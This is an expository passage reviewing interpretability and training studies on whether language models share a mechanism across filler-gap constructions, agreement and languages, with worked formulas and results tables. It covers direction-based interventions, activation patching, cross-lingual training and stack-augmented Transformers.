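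4. Let the network continue from the changed list, and check whether it now expects a full stop instead of *him*.

The "one respect" in step 3 is a direction *a*, which is itself a list of numbers, scaled to have length 1. A training program searches for the direction that makes the intervention work best on a set of example pairs, without changing the network. The new list is

b + (s·a − b·a) × a

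where s·a means multiplying the matching numbers in *s* and *a* and adding the results. For example, take lists of only two numbers, with a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (1, 2) and s = (4, 3). Then s·a is 4.8 and b·a is 2.2, so the program adds 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) to *b* and gets (2.56, 4.08). The new list has the source's value of 4.8 along *a*, but everything at right angles to *a* is unchanged.

Boguraev and colleagues measured the effect as the natural logarithm of the factor by which the intervention changed the odds. If *him* is nine times as probable as a full stop before the intervention, and a full stop is nine times as probable as *him* afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 81 and the effect is about 4.4.

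To test for a shared mechanism, researchers learn a direction in the network's activations from some constructions and apply it to another. If the network handled questions and clefts with unrelated surface rules, a direction learned from questions should have no systematic effect on clefts. Boguraev and colleagues tried this with seven constructions in the Pythia family of language models. In one version, they learned the direction from six constructions and applied it to the seventh.

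They also applied the directions to two kinds of control sentence. The first tested subject-verb agreement, which links distant words but involves no gap. The second offered the same choice between a full stop and *him*, but the choice depended on whether the verb was like *ran* or like *liked*. This second control checks whether a direction merely makes full stops more likely. In single-clause sentences, the directions had a significantly larger effect on held-out constructions than on either control at every position they tested. This is good evidence against a separate coincidence in each construction.

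However, the shared mechanism was not a clean grammatical rule. Even within one construction, it transferred less well between sentences about people and sentences about things, which standard accounts of English grammar treat alike. A direction learned from single-clause sentences also lost much of its effect in the middle of two-clause sentences, then recovered towards the final verb. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) similarly reports that, for phrases moved out of one of two verb phrases joined by *and*, the ordinary filler-gap mechanism transferred better the more strongly a network predicted a gap there.

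The training program may also find a direction that fits its example sentences rather than the grammar. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) tested this by learning directions from one set of words and templates and applying them to sentences built from another. The directions did not generalise well. Kumon and Yanaka then used *activation patching*, which replaces a component's entire output with its output from the other sentence. This method gave consistent results on both sets of sentences, and it cannot overfit in the same way because it does not learn a direction.

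Kumon and Yanaka used activation patching and still found a shared mechanism for filler-gap sentences. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the same three *attention heads*, which carry information from one word to another, contributed strongly in all seven constructions. When the researchers amplified these heads, the model usually got better at choosing the grammatical sentence in existing minimal pairs. It improved on filler-gap sentences and on subject-verb agreement when a phrase or clause containing another noun separated the subject from the verb.

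Kumon and Yanaka saw no noticeable improvement from these heads on polarity items or binding, though both depend on structure. Binding is the part of grammar that governs what a reflexive pronoun can refer to. When they patched eight constructions that allow *any* or *ever*, the components that mattered differed between constructions, perhaps because these words depend on meaning as well as structure. Pythia is a different kind of network from BERT, so these results do not explain BERT's, but they make it less safe to assume that success on questions and success on reflexives come from one mechanism.

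Transfer between filler-gap constructions also does not prove that a mechanism is specific to them. *Perturbation* (2026) argues that the design measures how closely the constructions are related, but not whether the mechanism distinguishes them from others. The two controls in Boguraev and colleagues' study answer part of this objection, but a cue such as "*who* came earlier, so expect a missing object" could still work in several constructions.

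### When does a shared mechanism appear?

The Pythia models were trained on far more text than a child hears. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) applied the trained-direction method to a smaller network trained on about 100 million words, including speech to children and subtitles from children's programmes. They compared questions such as "What did the doctor do?" with *topicalisation*, as in "The student, the teacher liked", which is very rare in speech to children.

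| Direction learned from | Tested on | Effect after 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 10.56 |
| Topicalisation | Topicalisation | 9.79 |
| Topicalisation | Questions | 7.82 |
| Questions | Topicalisation | 6.21 |

If the effects are natural logarithms, 10.56 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of nearly 40,000, and 6.21 to a factor of about 500. The network therefore shared much of its processing between the constructions, but some was specific to each. Desai and Nair had expected questions to help topicalisation more than the reverse, because questions are much more common. Instead, topicalisation helped questions more, although the difference disappeared with further training.

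The effects were close to zero after one million words, still weak at around 3 after ten million, and passed 8 only after about 50 million. Children show some sensitivity to these constructions at 18 months, long before they have heard that many words. Desai and Nair also warn that punctuation may have affected their results, because they extracted representations from full stops and question marks. Their experiment used only two constructions, so it protects less against such a cue than Boguraev and colleagues' controls did.

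An earlier study by Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, found hardly any sharing between filler-gap constructions. They took an LSTM trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia and retrained it with 864 extra sentences, half of them clefts and half similar sentences without a gap, such as "It is apparent that Mary bought cheese today". They reasoned that if the network had a shared representation, learning more about clefts should improve its predictions for other filler-gap constructions.

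The extra sentences did not teach the network topicalisation. They also made it worse at handling sentences like "These snacks are tough to buy here", where it no longer distinguished places that allow a gap from places that don't, such as inside a relative clause. Even 864 sentences in a topicalisation experiment taught the network only half the pattern. A filler made a gap less surprising, but it did not make an object in the gap's place more surprising. Howitt and colleagues concluded that the network learned each construction separately.

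This is evidence against automatic sharing, but sharing had few chances to appear in this experiment. The network had already learned the basic pattern for clefts, questions and "tough" sentences, so among simple sentences only topicalisation had much room to improve. The added sentences also made up only about 0.03% of the three million in its training data. And further training on clefts might not improve other constructions even if mature networks use common components for several of them.

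Kumon and Yanaka's results suggest how both findings could be true. They followed the Pythia models through training and found that the mechanism for questions inside statements ("I know who the man liked") had almost reached its final strength after 4,000 steps. For the rarer *pseudo-clefts*, which begin like "Who the man liked was", it was still developing after 10,000 steps. By the end of training, the models used the same mechanism for both. A network could therefore pass tests in two domains before it handles them in the same way, and a single test at the end of training would miss this.

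### Teaching the rule in another language

A network might also use the same mechanism in several languages. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applied the trained-direction method to multilingual networks. Directions learned from a grammatical phenomenon in one language affected the same phenomenon in others, significantly more than in control conditions. But the training data for such networks usually contain plenty of evidence for the rule in every language, so this transfer cannot show that the networks learned the rule in one language and extended it to the rest.

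Yamaguchi and colleagues trained networks in two stages, on a first language and then on English, with 50 million tokens per stage. They kept sentences that favour the structural rule for agreement out of the English text. In one condition, half of the first-language text supported the structural rule. In the other, they removed such sentences from that text too. Both groups of networks were trained on the same kind of English and given the same English test, so a surface cue in the test should help both. Subtracting one group's score from the other's removes much of this help.

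The table shows accuracy on computer-generated English pairs, where guessing would score 50%. "English" as a first language means both stages used English. The last two columns give the gain when the stages shared only 1,000 vocabulary items and when they shared none.

| First language | Without structural evidence | With it | Gain | Gain with 1,000 shared items | Gain with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
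| English | 56.04% | 61.49% | 5.45 | 5.76 | 0.79 |
| German | 52.83% | 54.52% | 1.68 | 2.69 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 51.07% | 52.11% | 1.04 | 1.64 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 51.24% | 51.77% | 0.53 | 0.13 | −0.26 |

The gains are small. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' statistical analysis, only the gains from English and German are clearly above zero with the full shared vocabulary. On a second test, which used natural sentences, only English produced a clear gain. German appeared to lower the score by 2.54 points, but that test had only 130 pairs, so the drop is about three pairs.

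A network stores each word or part of a word under a code number. In the condition with no shared vocabulary, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the English of the second stage new numbers, so that even *the* had a different number in each stage. The grammar was still identical, yet the gain from English fell from 5.45 points to 0.79. A general rule about subjects and verbs should apply whatever the words are, but the networks could hardly use what they had learned without familiar words.

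Sharing only 1,000 vocabulary items was enough to return the gain from English to its original level. Those items were common, however, and made up about 60% of the English text. Yamaguchi and colleagues also kept the network's inner layers fixed while it learned the second language, and a network that could adjust them might connect the languages differently.

Even the English gain does not prove that the networks learned a structural rule. The sentences that support such a rule are also longer and put more words between subject and verb. The average distance in the English text was 4.33 words, compared with 1.64 in the text without these sentences. The networks may have learned to look further back, or to make the verb agree with the first noun. Either would help with "Dogs on the donkey play the cello". Testing agreement inside a relative clause, as in "The dogs that the donkey likes play",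 would help to separate these explanations, because the first noun is the wrong one for *likes*.

### Adding a stack to the network

If a preference for structure explains good results in several domains, strengthening that preference should improve the results in all of them. DuSell and Cotterell tried to strengthen it by adding a *stack* to their Transformers. A stack is a form of memory in which items are added and removed only at the top, so a program can use it to set aside an unfinished phrase, deal with a clause inside it, and then return to the phrase. Their most successful version, a *nondeterministic* stack, can consider many analyses of a sentence at once. They did not give the networks any grammatical trees, and they made every network about the same size.

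The table compares a plain Transformer with one that had a single nondeterministic stack layer. Each score is an average over five training runs. The "key part" is the first word of a question, the second word of a passive, or the form of the main verb in the tense task. In the last two columns, the whole output must be correct.

| Task | Key part structural: plain | Key part structural: stack | Key part linear: stack | Whole output structural: plain | Whole output structural: stack |
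|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | 64.5% | 73.2% | 26.8% | 0.5% | 31.8% |
| German questions | 86.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Tense | 14.5% | 47.6% | 52.3% | 14.5% | 41.6% |
| English passives | 52.6% | 61.2% | 38.3% | 0% | 0% |

The stack clearly raised the share of English questions that were correct from beginning to end, and it greatly weakened the linear preference in the tense task but did not quite reverse it. The other changes are harder to interpret. For passives, the stack network's runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 46 percentage points) that an average gain of 8.6 points means little, and its linear answers increased too. A simpler kind of stack lowered the first-word score on English questions to 32.5%, so adding a stack does not by itself produce a preference for structure.

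The results on German questions show that partial scores can mislead. The stack network always produced the right first word but got the whole question right only 0.4% of the time. Its outputs rarely matched the linear rule either, so neither the structural rule nor the linear rule describes its behavior.

Judged by the key part, the stack network and the plain Transformer each preferred the structural answer in three of the four tasks, so counting domains would make them look equally structural. They differ only in how much their scores moved when DuSell and Cotterell changed the design, and those shifts point to a stronger structural preference in two of the four tasks.
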